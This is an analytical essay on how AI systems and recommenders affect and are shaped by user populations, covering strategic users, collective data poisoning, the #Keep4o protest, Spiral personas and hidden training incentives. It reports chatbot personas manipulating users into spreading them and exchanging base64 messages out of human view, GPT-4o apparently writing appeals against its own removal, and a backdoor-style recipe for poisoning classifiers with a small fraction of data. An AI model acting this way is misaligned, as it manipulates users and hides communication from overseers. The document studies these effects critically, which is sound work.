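A service that tracked only average attention would record a steady 2 while A lost interest and B gained it. That average is still enough to predict the next one as long as both viewers get the same videos, but not if the videos are personalised. Suppose the service gives A videos of quality 2 and B videos of quality 0 from the second step on. Average quality is still 1 and average attention is still 2, but B watches nothing and average watch time rises to 3 and then 3.5.

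The two viewers in this example have states but no aims, so they are no more strategic than a room that warms and cools. Formal interaction models can also describe users with aims, and Dean and colleagues count strategic classification as one such model, but the modeller has to build the users' aims and beliefs into the functions.

### Listeners who train their recommender

Recommender systems usually rely on the assumption that a listener's reaction to a song depends on the song and not on the algorithm that chose it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked songs at random from the same pool for everyone, whatever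 the listener did, so the groups of listeners differed only in what they had been led to believe.

Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. They then liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs. Those who read that it would give more weight to listening time liked or disliked an average of 6.4. People who read neither message fell in between.

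The experiment also varied what people stood to gain. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the rest believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

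Participants might have just done what the instructions hinted at. Cen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of controls the instructions hadn't mentioned, such as the pause button. But the promise of recommendations may have made people more attentive, which could increase all kinds of clicks even if nobody was trying to shape their recommendations. The evidence on listening time was weaker. People who read that it mattered varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

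In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they do similar things on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods. If so, the data a platform collects under one algorithm may be a poor guide to how the same people would behave under another.

Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, sees a system's sensitivity to users' behaviour as a form of user agency, whereas designers who worry about gaming see it as a weakness. Curmei measures the highest probability with which a user could get a recommender to suggest a given item by changing their own behaviour within allowed limits. If that probability is close to zero, the user has almost no way to get the item recommended, and the cause is the system rather than the user's choices.

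### What a small group can do

A single user can reshape their own recommendations but has little hope of changing a model that learns from millions of people. Groups have more leverage. Twitter users have tried to stop the site's algorithm from promoting harmful posts by sharing screenshots of them instead of the originals. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) cite this case in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* and ask how large a group has to be to influence an algorithm.

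In their model, a fraction α of the population agrees on a way to change its data. The firm then trains on a mixture of the group's data, P*, and ordinary data, P₀:

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.

Suppose the members want a classifier to link some signal, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, to a label they choose, such as "qualified". They put the signal in their own data together with that label. They succeed if the trained classifier later gives the label to people who show the signal. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. If the firm picks the best possible classifier for the mixture, the probability of success S(α) satisfies

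S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ.

The best classifier follows the majority of examples that contain the signal, so a smaller group can succeed when the signal is rarer in ordinary data. If 1% of users join and one ordinary data point in a thousand contains the signal, the group's examples outnumber the ordinary ones with the signal by about ten to one, and the bound guarantees success at least 90% of the time. If only 0.1% join, the two kinds of example are about equally common and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

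Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, and altered some of the training data as a collective might. When they changed both the text and the labels, they could reliably control the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model reliably included the target skill among its tags but did not reliably rank it first.

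Better training made the model easier to influence, as the theory predicts, because a more accurate model picks up rare patterns more readily. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that ratings from a single ordinary user can change how a chatbot's language model behaves for everyone.

The résumé experiments involved no actual freelancers, so they show what a group could do once it had formed. Forming the group is a separate problem, because people can benefit from a campaign without joining. Suppose each member loses c by joining and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit. Then joining is worthwhile only if S(α) − c > γS(α), or S(α) > c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get 60% of the benefit, S(α), the chance of success, has to exceed one half. For the one-in-a-thousand signal, the bound guarantees this once about 0.2% of users have joined, and after that everyone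 has a reason to join. But on a service with a billion users, two million people would first have to join at a loss to themselves.

The value of controlling a prediction also depends on how much the prediction matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if promotion by a platform adds β to a seller's revenue, the collective gains at least S(α)β per member on average. Users therefore have more reason to organise against a platform that strongly affects their lives.

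Later work makes the setting more realistic. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members can pool their data to estimate their chances of success before they act. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers firms that train with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's data affects the model. Groups may also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives limits on success with several groups and noisy coordination.

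### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also organise without changing the training data. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it as a tool, including 6% that did both.

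Lai also examined what turned private loss into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of other posts. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Posts about lost choice were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. The sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a hashtag are writing for an audience, so the posts are a poor guide to what most users felt.

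The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, where people who dislike a change leave, and voice, where they stay and complain. Lai argues that exit to another company's chatbot made little sense to many of these users, because they thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, which only OpenAI could supply. They used voice instead, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. Unlike the résumé collective, which worked through a learning algorithm, the campaign persuaded the people in charge.

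The success lasted six months. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and other uses elsewhere. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Developers kept access through OpenAI's programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

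Some users now tried exit after all and tried to replace the model themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

In August OpenAI gave way to users who had argued with it, but in the new year it pointed to how few people still used the model.

### The objective attitude

When users complained that OpenAI had taken away a right, OpenAI could not have answered them by modelling their behaviour, however accurately. The philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* describes what such a model leaves out. In ordinary life we respond to other people with gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings because we hold them answerable for how they treat us. Strawson contrasted this with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". He thought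 we can fight and even negotiate with someone we see this way, but cannot reason with them.

The moral objection to the environment view is that it encourages developers to take the objective attitude towards all their users at once. Developers then treat complaints as a number to reduce, without asking whether the complaints are fair.

This objection also applies to game theory, because a model can include users' goals, beliefs and cunning and still represent users purely as obstacles. Jury anticipates Contestant's moves much as a chess player would, and the game does not require Jury to justify the rule.

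But Strawson did not think the objective attitude was always wrong. He accepted that we sometimes take it even towards ordinary adults, for reasons of policy, out of curiosity, or to relieve the strains of involvement. An epidemiologist who describes a city by its infection rates does not wrong its residents. So the objection has little force against modelling a population as an environment, but more against a developer who takes only this attitude and would see no difference between a user with a good argument and one with a bad argument if both were equally likely to cancel.

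### When a best response is just another map

A defender of the environment view can accept all of this and still use the same mathematics. Adding up the families' best responses to each possible cut-off gives a distribution map, as it did for the bank's loan applicants, and the school can work with the map alone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) accordingly treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction.

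This reply works if people respond separately to the model now in use, but it is harder to defend if they also consider how their behaviour will affect later models. The listeners studied by Cen and colleagues all heard randomly chosen songs, yet they behaved differently depending on how they thought the algorithm would learn from them. A map whose only input is the current model cannot represent this, because people can produce different data under the same model. One could add the expected training method as a second input. But then a developer who announces a new way of using feedback will change the feedback, and data collected under the old method may no longer apply.

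Coordination is harder to accommodate. If everyone follows the joining rule described above, each person has a reason to join a collective if, and only if, it is large enough. The same people facing the same model can therefore produce two very different distributions, depending perhaps on whether a hashtag catches on, so D(θ) has no single value.

Users who leave a service drop out of its data. Whether they leave depends on what else is available, so one company's map has to include its competitors' models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple market in which competition between just two firms with interchangeable services leaves neither with any power to steer users, because users can switch instead of adapting. Curmei studies a market in which users move towards the services that predict them best, while each service retrains on the users it has. The only stable outcome is that the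 services divide up the population and specialise. A developer in such a market could see its predictions improve with every release and wrongly conclude that its users were adapting to the model, when the people it predicted badly had moved to other services.

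## The view that users are a medium that carries a model's influence

A distribution map and a game both describe only how users respond to a system. But what users post, advise or build can also affect people who have never opened the product, and some of it may reach the next model. Some researchers study this with a theory from neuroscience about prediction and action. Others ask whether patterns of text spread through users as parasites spread through hosts.

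### Changing beliefs or changing the world

Active inference starts from the idea that a brain constantly predicts what its senses will report. There are two ways to reduce the difference between prediction and report, called the prediction error. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea but isn't, and who can either drop the expectation or pick up the cup. According to the theory, much the same machinery handles both perception and action. Kulveit thinks most neuroscientists accept this account of perception, but that its extension to action is more controversial.

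A system that only minimised prediction error would have no reason to prefer a warm room to a cold one, as long as it could predict the temperature. Active inference therefore adds fixed priors, which are predictions that never update and which play the role that goals play in other theories. If a brain always predicts a normal body temperature, a chill causes an error that it can remove only by acting, for example by putting on a jacket.

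Kulveit and colleagues apply this to language models. Training resembles perception, because the model receives text and adjusts itself to predict it better. Pezzulo and colleagues had argued that a basic difference remains, since living things learn by acting on their surroundings and generative AI does not. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this is mostly a matter of degree, because a model's outputs already change the world in several ways:

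- Web pages include text that a model wrote.
- People ask a chatbot for a plan and carry it out.
- Other software takes the model's text as input.
- People learn a concept from a chatbot and then think about things differently.

Proponents of this view call every token that a model produces in conversation a micro-action. A chatbot can affect the physical world through a person who carries out its plan.

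This notion of action requires no intention, so by the same standard a newspaper horoscope acts on its readers. A language model could be different because it or its successor receives text that the model's outputs have changed.

### A slow and thin return

Kulveit and colleagues noted that in 2023 developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and that the effects of the old model mostly did not reach the new one's training. They call a feedback loop tighter when it runs faster, when successive versions share more of their weights, and when interactions with users make up more of the training data.

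An invented example shows why the last of these matters. Suppose a chatbot uses a certain comparison in 10% of its explanations of inflation, while people use it in 2% of theirs. If 1% of new explanations use the comparison at the chatbot's rate, it appears in 2.08% of new explanations overall. That closes 1% of the gap between the two rates, and for them to match, retraining has to close the other 99% by lowering the chatbot's rate. If half of all new explanations followed the chatbot's rate, the two rates would meet at 6%.

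One reply is that the loop is already closed within a conversation, because each word a chatbot produces joins the text it is reading and shapes the next word. The chatbot can also ask a question and receive the answer. When Filan raised the point about words, Kulveit largely agreed, but compared the result to a short-term memory that nobody stores. The conversation does not by itself update the model, and most of the model's training happened without any such loop. The same limit applies to agents that run code and see it fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this feedback arrives mostly as text in the current session and changes the weights only if developers train on the records.

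The reply shows that a chatbot can act on a user and observe the result. This makes the user an environment rather than a medium, because the user doesn't have to pass anything on to anyone else.

### The predictions since 2023

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the feedback loop for commercial reasons, and this has partly happened. They had not counted ordinary training on human ratings as part of the loop, because it involved no feedback from deployment, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 used ratings from people using the product. Feedback can also reach models more slowly, through retraining on text that earlier models influenced.

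They also predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves. Kulveit compares the model to a person who sees the world only through hundreds of security cameras in a large building. This person could find themselves on the screens by remembering that they are wearing a blue coat, but it would be quicker to wave a hand and watch for the movement.

The evidence so far mostly shows models identifying themselves from descriptions rather than from the effects of their own actions. Kulveit told Filan that chatbots from other companies often call themselves ChatGPT, as he would expect of models that had read about chatbots online. They would be less likely to make this mistake if they could recognise the effects of their own actions. Similarly, *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* points out that the Sydney persona later models recall need not closely match the original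 chatbot, because so much of the surviving text is other people's writing about it. In both cases, text about a deployed system seems to have reached its successors or rivals, so a return path from deployment to training seems to exist. Neither case shows that a model noticed its own influence. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports no known test of whether acting in the world changes a model's internal representations.

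The remaining prediction is that models will pull the world towards their own expectations. For this to happen, a model's habits would have to change what people write, a later model would have to train on that writing, and training would have to preserve the habits because they now predict the text better. Neither the ChatGPT confusion nor Sydney meets all three conditions. Whether training gives a model any incentive to bring them about is a separate dispute.

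The direction of a model's influence is also unclear. Kulveit suggested that the later stages of training might act a little like fixed priors, because they set what the model predicts a helpful assistant would say. Filan objected that people can strip the safety training from very large models for less than $100, which suggests that it is not as basic as a human prior like a fixed body temperature. Kulveit agreed that the mechanism is quite different in humans, who build their whole picture of the world around their fixed priors from the start.

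### Spiral personas

In 2025 many users began posting on behalf of chatbots that claimed to have woken up. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, calls these characters Spiral Personas, after their quasi-religious obsession with "the Spiral", a symbol of consciousness and unity among AIs. She searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and used no AI in case it sabotaged the work. She describes a typical course, though its timing and order vary:

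- *Awakening (April 2025).* A user, nearly always of GPT-4o, reports that their chatbot has awakened.
- *Dyad (May).* The user introduces the persona on Reddit and the two post as a pair, or "dyad". The user's earlier interests fade from the account.
- *Project (June).* The pair starts a forum or website, writes a manifesto or campaigns for AI rights.
- *Spiral (July).* The AI writes almost everything, and personas hold long exchanges with one another through their users.
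- *Recovery (August).* Some users break away, often after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie, and activity falls once OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o.

Two kinds of text let users carry a persona from one chat to another. A *seed* is a short prompt that users share to bring out this kind of persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. A *spore* is a larger file that defines one particular persona, so that a user can revive it later or move it to another company's model. In a follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports that users have transferred the behaviour to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and that about 30% of cases led to a project.

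These users are literally a medium. One of them wrote, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read without a decoder, and their users kept passing the messages along. Some text also went back to the developer. During the campaign to restore GPT-4o, an OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the appeals he received.

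### What the sample can show

A search like this can show that something exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is. Lopez later put the total at about 10,000 cases, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). That would be about one case for every 50,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025, plus an unknown number of cases in which the user never posted.

The missing private cases may also make spreading look more common than it is. Lopez found people through their public posts, so nearly everyone in the sample was spreading something, and users who had the same conversations but told nobody were left out. The 30% who started projects are therefore 30% of people already willing to post. The share among all users with such a persona could be much lower.

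Lopez lists factors that seemed to make people susceptible, including heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism. These are only impressions, because there was no comparison group of similar Reddit users without such a persona. The AI also wrote most of the posts, so they are weak evidence of what the users themselves believed.

Private chat logs fill a small part of this gap. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people whose attachment to a chatbot had turned harmful. Their conversations typically included intimate language, mistaken beliefs that the AI was sentient, and chatbot replies that encouraged the user's sense of grandeur. Lopez found much the same in public posts, so these themes probably don't depend on having an audience. But the logs are from people who were harmed, so they don't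 represent ordinary users either.

### Selection without intent

Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the language model as more like its habitat. She thinks most of these personas are parasitic, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but probably not malicious. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay written in response, argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, rather than the persona or the model itself, and that the persona is more like a symptom.

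On this account, a pattern can spread aggressively even if nobody intends it to. Suppose two seeds start with 100 copies each. Each copy of the first leads to an average of 1.2 copies the following week, and each copy of the second to 0.8. After five weeks there are about 249 copies of the first and 33 of the second, so the first makes up 88% of the total. The persona that the first seed produces might sincerely want only friendship. It might also express distress at being forgotten, and if distress moves people to share the seed, distressed personas will become more common whether or not the distress is real. The essay concludes that one cannot judge a pattern by its persona's kindness, even if that kindness is real.

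*Cognition spaces* (2026) argues that for most of history, ideas could persist only in human minds and institutions, but language models can now easily copy and recombine them. It suggests that over long periods, selection might come to act on pairs of humans and AIs. This is a conjecture about the future, and no measured case supports it.

*Persona Parasitology* also makes falsifiable predictions. In biology, a parasite that needs a long relationship with its host does better if it does little harm, while one that needs the host only briefly can do more harm and still spread. A persona that lives in a private relationship should therefore be less harmful than one that gets its user to post constantly, and one that spreads through training data could be the most harmful, since the user only has to upload a manifesto once. Lopez's sample can't be used to test this because it leaves out private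 relationships.

The essay also predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to its own route, and said that a single uniform pattern in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. In August 2026, TechRepublic was still describing one pattern, with the same talk of consciousness, AI rights and the Spiral. Posts had fallen sharply after GPT-4o's final removal in February, although about half of Lopez's original accounts remained active. The prediction seems to be failing, though the essay allowed that strains would take longer to appear if few people were affected. Journalists also weren't looking for distinct strains and may have missed them.

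Selection for spread occurs among AI agents in the laboratory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had one agent pass an idea to another in a short exchange, wiped the conversation so that only the second agent's files remained, and then introduced that agent to a new one. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread to more agents when each agent that holds it meets more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is one in five.

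Some ideas kept spreading for ten rounds while their content drifted. A message about AI rights stopped mentioning rights and kept only a promise to treat other minds as real. Agents preserved the parts they would pass on, as the replication argument would predict. But the researchers had developed these messages to spread, and the messages passed between AI agents, not people. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and a search of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found several attempts to spread such messages but none that was very successful.

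### Hosts who choose

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* argues that the parasite analogy ignores why people choose to post. Someone who believes a sentient being is trapped and asking for help will naturally publish its appeals, which may be misguided altruism but is hardly infection. The commenter compares Lopez's account to a study of Christianity that describes how believers copy scripture and build churches but never mentions that they think it is true.

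Another commenter replied that the truth of a claim makes no difference to its spread, so personas that claim to be sentient will outcompete those that don't. The critic then asked why such claims help a persona spread. The obvious answer is that people feel obliged to help a being that might suffer, which is a fact about human psychology. Anyone using a theory that treats people as passive hosts can only identify the fit texts by seeing which ones spread.

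Lopez answered that a host's consent doesn't settle whether something is a parasite, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and eager to share the feeling. She also thinks that many users act partly from a sense of self-importance that the chatbot encouraged. Her reply is a reasonable defence of the word "parasite", but it doesn't answer the complaint about prediction. Her point about self-importance even supports that complaint, because flattery is another psychological reason for spreading a text. The selection argument can explain why a persona's sincerity doesn't guarantee that it is safe. But predicting which persona will spread next requires knowing what users want and believe, as the view of users as agents assumes.

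Other critics doubt that much was spreading. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* thinks that training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk because some users loved it, and that the seeds and secret codes were decoration. The commenter points out that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone, as one would expect if the product had been causing them.

### Telling a carried pattern from a fashion

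Similar posts from thousands of people could have three explanations. One model may have told each person the same thing separately. People may have copied one another because they liked or believed what they read. Or each chatbot that adopted the pattern may have led its user to pass it on.

Counting how many cases came from an earlier case can separate the first explanation from the other two. If each case causes an average of R new cases, then over a whole wave of N cases, RN came from another case and the rest arose separately. If R was 0.1, 9,000 of Lopez's estimated 10,000 cases were not caused by seeds or posts.

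Several facts suggest a low R. CivAI reports that the behaviour usually arose without a seed. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* says that many accounts got practically no response. Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find their private insights in other people's posts, and that these users thought someone had stolen them. She also induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data end in August 2024, before the first case she knows of. That model cannot have learned the pattern from the posts, although her prompts may have supplied some of it. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, talk of resonance, mirrors and consciousness kept appearing whatever idea the agents were spreading, so language models may simply tend to talk this way.

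ChatGPT's memory feature reached Europe later than the United States, but Europeans could read the same Reddit posts as everyone else. European cases should therefore lag behind American ones if memory caused the wave, but not if the posts did.

Fashion is harder to rule out, because people copy one another in a fashion too. An experiment could compare two seeds for a harmless persona, say one devoted to lighthouses, that are identical except that one also leads the chatbot to suggest sharing it. Researchers would give each seed to randomly chosen volunteers and put a different invented place name in each so they could recognise later copies. If both seeds spread equally well, people are passing on what they like. If the seed with the suggestion leaves more copies round after round, and those copies still contain the suggestion, the chatbot's words are adding to the spread beyond what people's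 liking for lighthouses can explain.

Neither method would detect a pattern that spreads through training data, because a post can reach a model that way without any human reading it. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant for future models, and Lopez has urged developers to leave such text out of their training data. A developer could test whether including the text matters by training two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without, and comparing how readily each starts talking about the Spiral in long conversations.

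## The objection that no single system is acting on the population

A sceptic can accept everything researchers have found by modelling users as an environment, as agents or as a medium, and still deny that any single system is acting on the population.

Between updates, a chatbot's weights stay fixed. It runs in thousands of separate conversations at once, and none affects the others. Nothing rewards the model for what happens across conversations, so no copy of it gains anything later if a reply makes someone more trusting or easier to please. Only the developer deals with the population as a whole, since it collects the ratings, sets the targets and picks the next version. Similarly, a diet book may change what millions of people eat, but we would say that its author and publisher, not the book, were acting on the public.

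Users disagree about who is responsible when a chatbot flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users called the flattery a deliberate business decision and some blamed other users, while only about 0.05% of the discussion blamed training on human feedback.

### Acting and merely having effects

To answer this objection, we need a test that separates acting on something from merely affecting it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30%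 of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Unlike the textbook definition of an agent, this one excludes thermostats. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process of most reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

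This supports the sceptic about the frozen model. If flattery began to drive users away, a frozen chatbot would keep flattering them until someone retrained it. Language models are a less clear case than thermostats, though, because users can tell them that something has changed. A chatbot will often stop praising a user who says that praise is annoying, even though its weights stay the same. But it is then adapting only to that user, and it would need information about the population to adapt to the population as a whole.

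### One policy in millions of conversations

Separate conversations can still add up to a large influence. Suppose a million people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser's quirks push the client's opinion one point up or down with equal probability. The pushes nearly cancel, and the average opinion typically moves by about a thousandth of a point. If all million instead consult one chatbot whose quirk pushes every opinion one point in the same direction, the average moves by a full point. The chatbot's copies don't need to communicate to have this effect, because their shared weights give them all the same quirk.

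This is a good reason to study one model's effect on a whole population, but a common cause need not have a goal. A water company that changes the minerals in its supply affects a whole city, and the diet book has the same text in every copy. The sceptic can therefore accept that the model is a common cause and still call its influence a side effect. A fuller answer has to identify something that selects outputs because of how they change people.

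### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a training method can do this without anyone intending it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by changing its readers' interests or driving away unpredictable readers. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted.

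They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple problems, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In the first, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average 0, and its loss is the squared error. In any single round, the best guess for both is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has an expected loss of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about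 0.25 to the loss on that number but removes the loss of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

Ordinary training does not produce this trick, and the incentive to guess high stays hidden. Each update moves the guesses in the direction that would have lowered the loss in the round just played, which on average is towards 0. A high guess makes the number easier to guess one round later, but the update for that round takes the easier number as given and does not credit the earlier guess.

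Population-based training supplements ordinary training with an outer loop that selects among whole models. It trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. If one learner's second guess happens to be above 0.5, its first number becomes easy, its score improves, and the outer loop copies it. The measure of performance is unchanged, but the outer loop compares whole learners, whose latest scores include the benefits of what they did in earlier rounds.

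Learners without an outer loop almost always passed the test, but those with population-based training often failed it, especially when there were many learners and they were compared frequently.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current round's score by half a point but lowers the next round's score by one point, so constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −0.5. The researchers gave future rewards no weight, so the learner should have defected, and with ordinary training it did. With population-based training it often cooperated, even when the outer loop compared learners after every round. This is probably because a learner that is cooperating now is likely to have cooperated in the last round too, so its current score tends to be higher.

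Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also led to persistent cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, without an outer loop. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, but it shows that giving the future no weight does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the site showed a reader an article at the top of the page, readers of that type became more interested in its topic. They also became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. In each of 20 trials, 20 small neural networks recommended articles, each to its own copy of the readership. The researchers ran every trial with and without an outer loop that compared the networks' accuracy every ten steps.

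With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the readership changed faster, and readers' interests moved further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

Accurate recommenders might simply change their readers more, so comparing networks of equal accuracy is more informative. Above 60% accuracy, networks with an outer loop shifted their readers more than equally accurate networks without one. At low accuracy, the networks with an outer loop shifted readers less, perhaps because only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive. The researchers built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a method of selection can amplify such a shift, but not that real readers change in this way.

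They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices accuracy to make its readers more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours this behaviour. Readers may still change, for instance because of a good argument, and Krueger and colleagues did not want to prevent that.

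Swapping greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests, although in one setup learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With an outer loop, swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far the news site's readers shifted. The researchers think the method does not suit that setting, because the copies of the readership diverge and may need different recommendations.

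### A/B tests as an outer loop

A developer who uses A/B tests to decide which version of a chatbot to launch also selects among whole models. Krueger and colleagues did not test this kind of selection, so the parallel is an inference from their results.

Suppose version A satisfies 70% of its test users every week. Version B satisfies 68% in the first week, but its users become easier to please, so the figure rises by one percentage point each week. A would win a one-week test, but B would win a six-week test with an average of 70.5%. Developers have good reasons to run longer tests, since some harms take weeks to appear, but a longer test also gives a version more credit for changing its users.

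The incentive would largely disappear if users switched randomly between versions with every message, because A would then benefit equally from whatever B did to people. Keeping each user on one version makes that version's effects easier to measure but removes this protection.

The pressure from such tests may be weak, because a chatbot gets only a handful of major updates a year, while population-based training makes many rounds of copies. Staff can also reject a version that scores well, although OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts.

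### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a way to tell whether a recommender has learned to benefit from changing people. They compare the policy that training produced with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users later want. If the two policies would recommend different things in any situation, the recommender is, by their definition, exploiting *user tampering*.

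A recommender that shows a reader two articles can illustrate the comparison. Suppose the reader clicks on a gardening article half the time. They click on a first scandal story 30% of the time, but seeing one gives them a taste for scandal, so they click on a second 80% of the time.

| First article | Second article | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if articles could not change readers |
|---|---|---|---|
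| Gardening | Gardening | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gardening | Scandal | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scandal | Gardening | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scandal | Scandal | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Training for total clicks produces a recommender that shows two scandal stories. If readers could not change, the same training would produce a recommender that shows two gardening articles, so the first recommender is tampering. A recommender trained only for the next click starts with gardening whether or not readers can change, and never creates the taste for scandal.

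Taken literally, though, the definition also covers the short-sighted recommender. Suppose a reader has already seen a scandal story, perhaps because the recommender was trying out articles at random. The short-sighted recommender will now show another, whereas in the other world it would return to gardening. The policies differ here, but the recommender is only responding to tastes that have already changed. To detect steering in this example, one should compare the first recommendations, made before the reader's tastes change.

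The test does not depend on what a recommender understands or intends. It compares two runs of training, so a positive result means that the actor is the training process rather than the frozen policy. The test is hard to carry out because nobody can retrain a real system on people it cannot influence. A developer could approximate this by training on people who each see only one recommendation.

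Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering. In user tampering, the reward for a click stays the same while the reader changes. They treat the reader as part of the recommender's environment, so most remedies for reward tampering don't carry over.

In their simulation, five readers ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and each received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When partisan readers saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender had a record of recommendations and clicks but no direct information about these probabilities.

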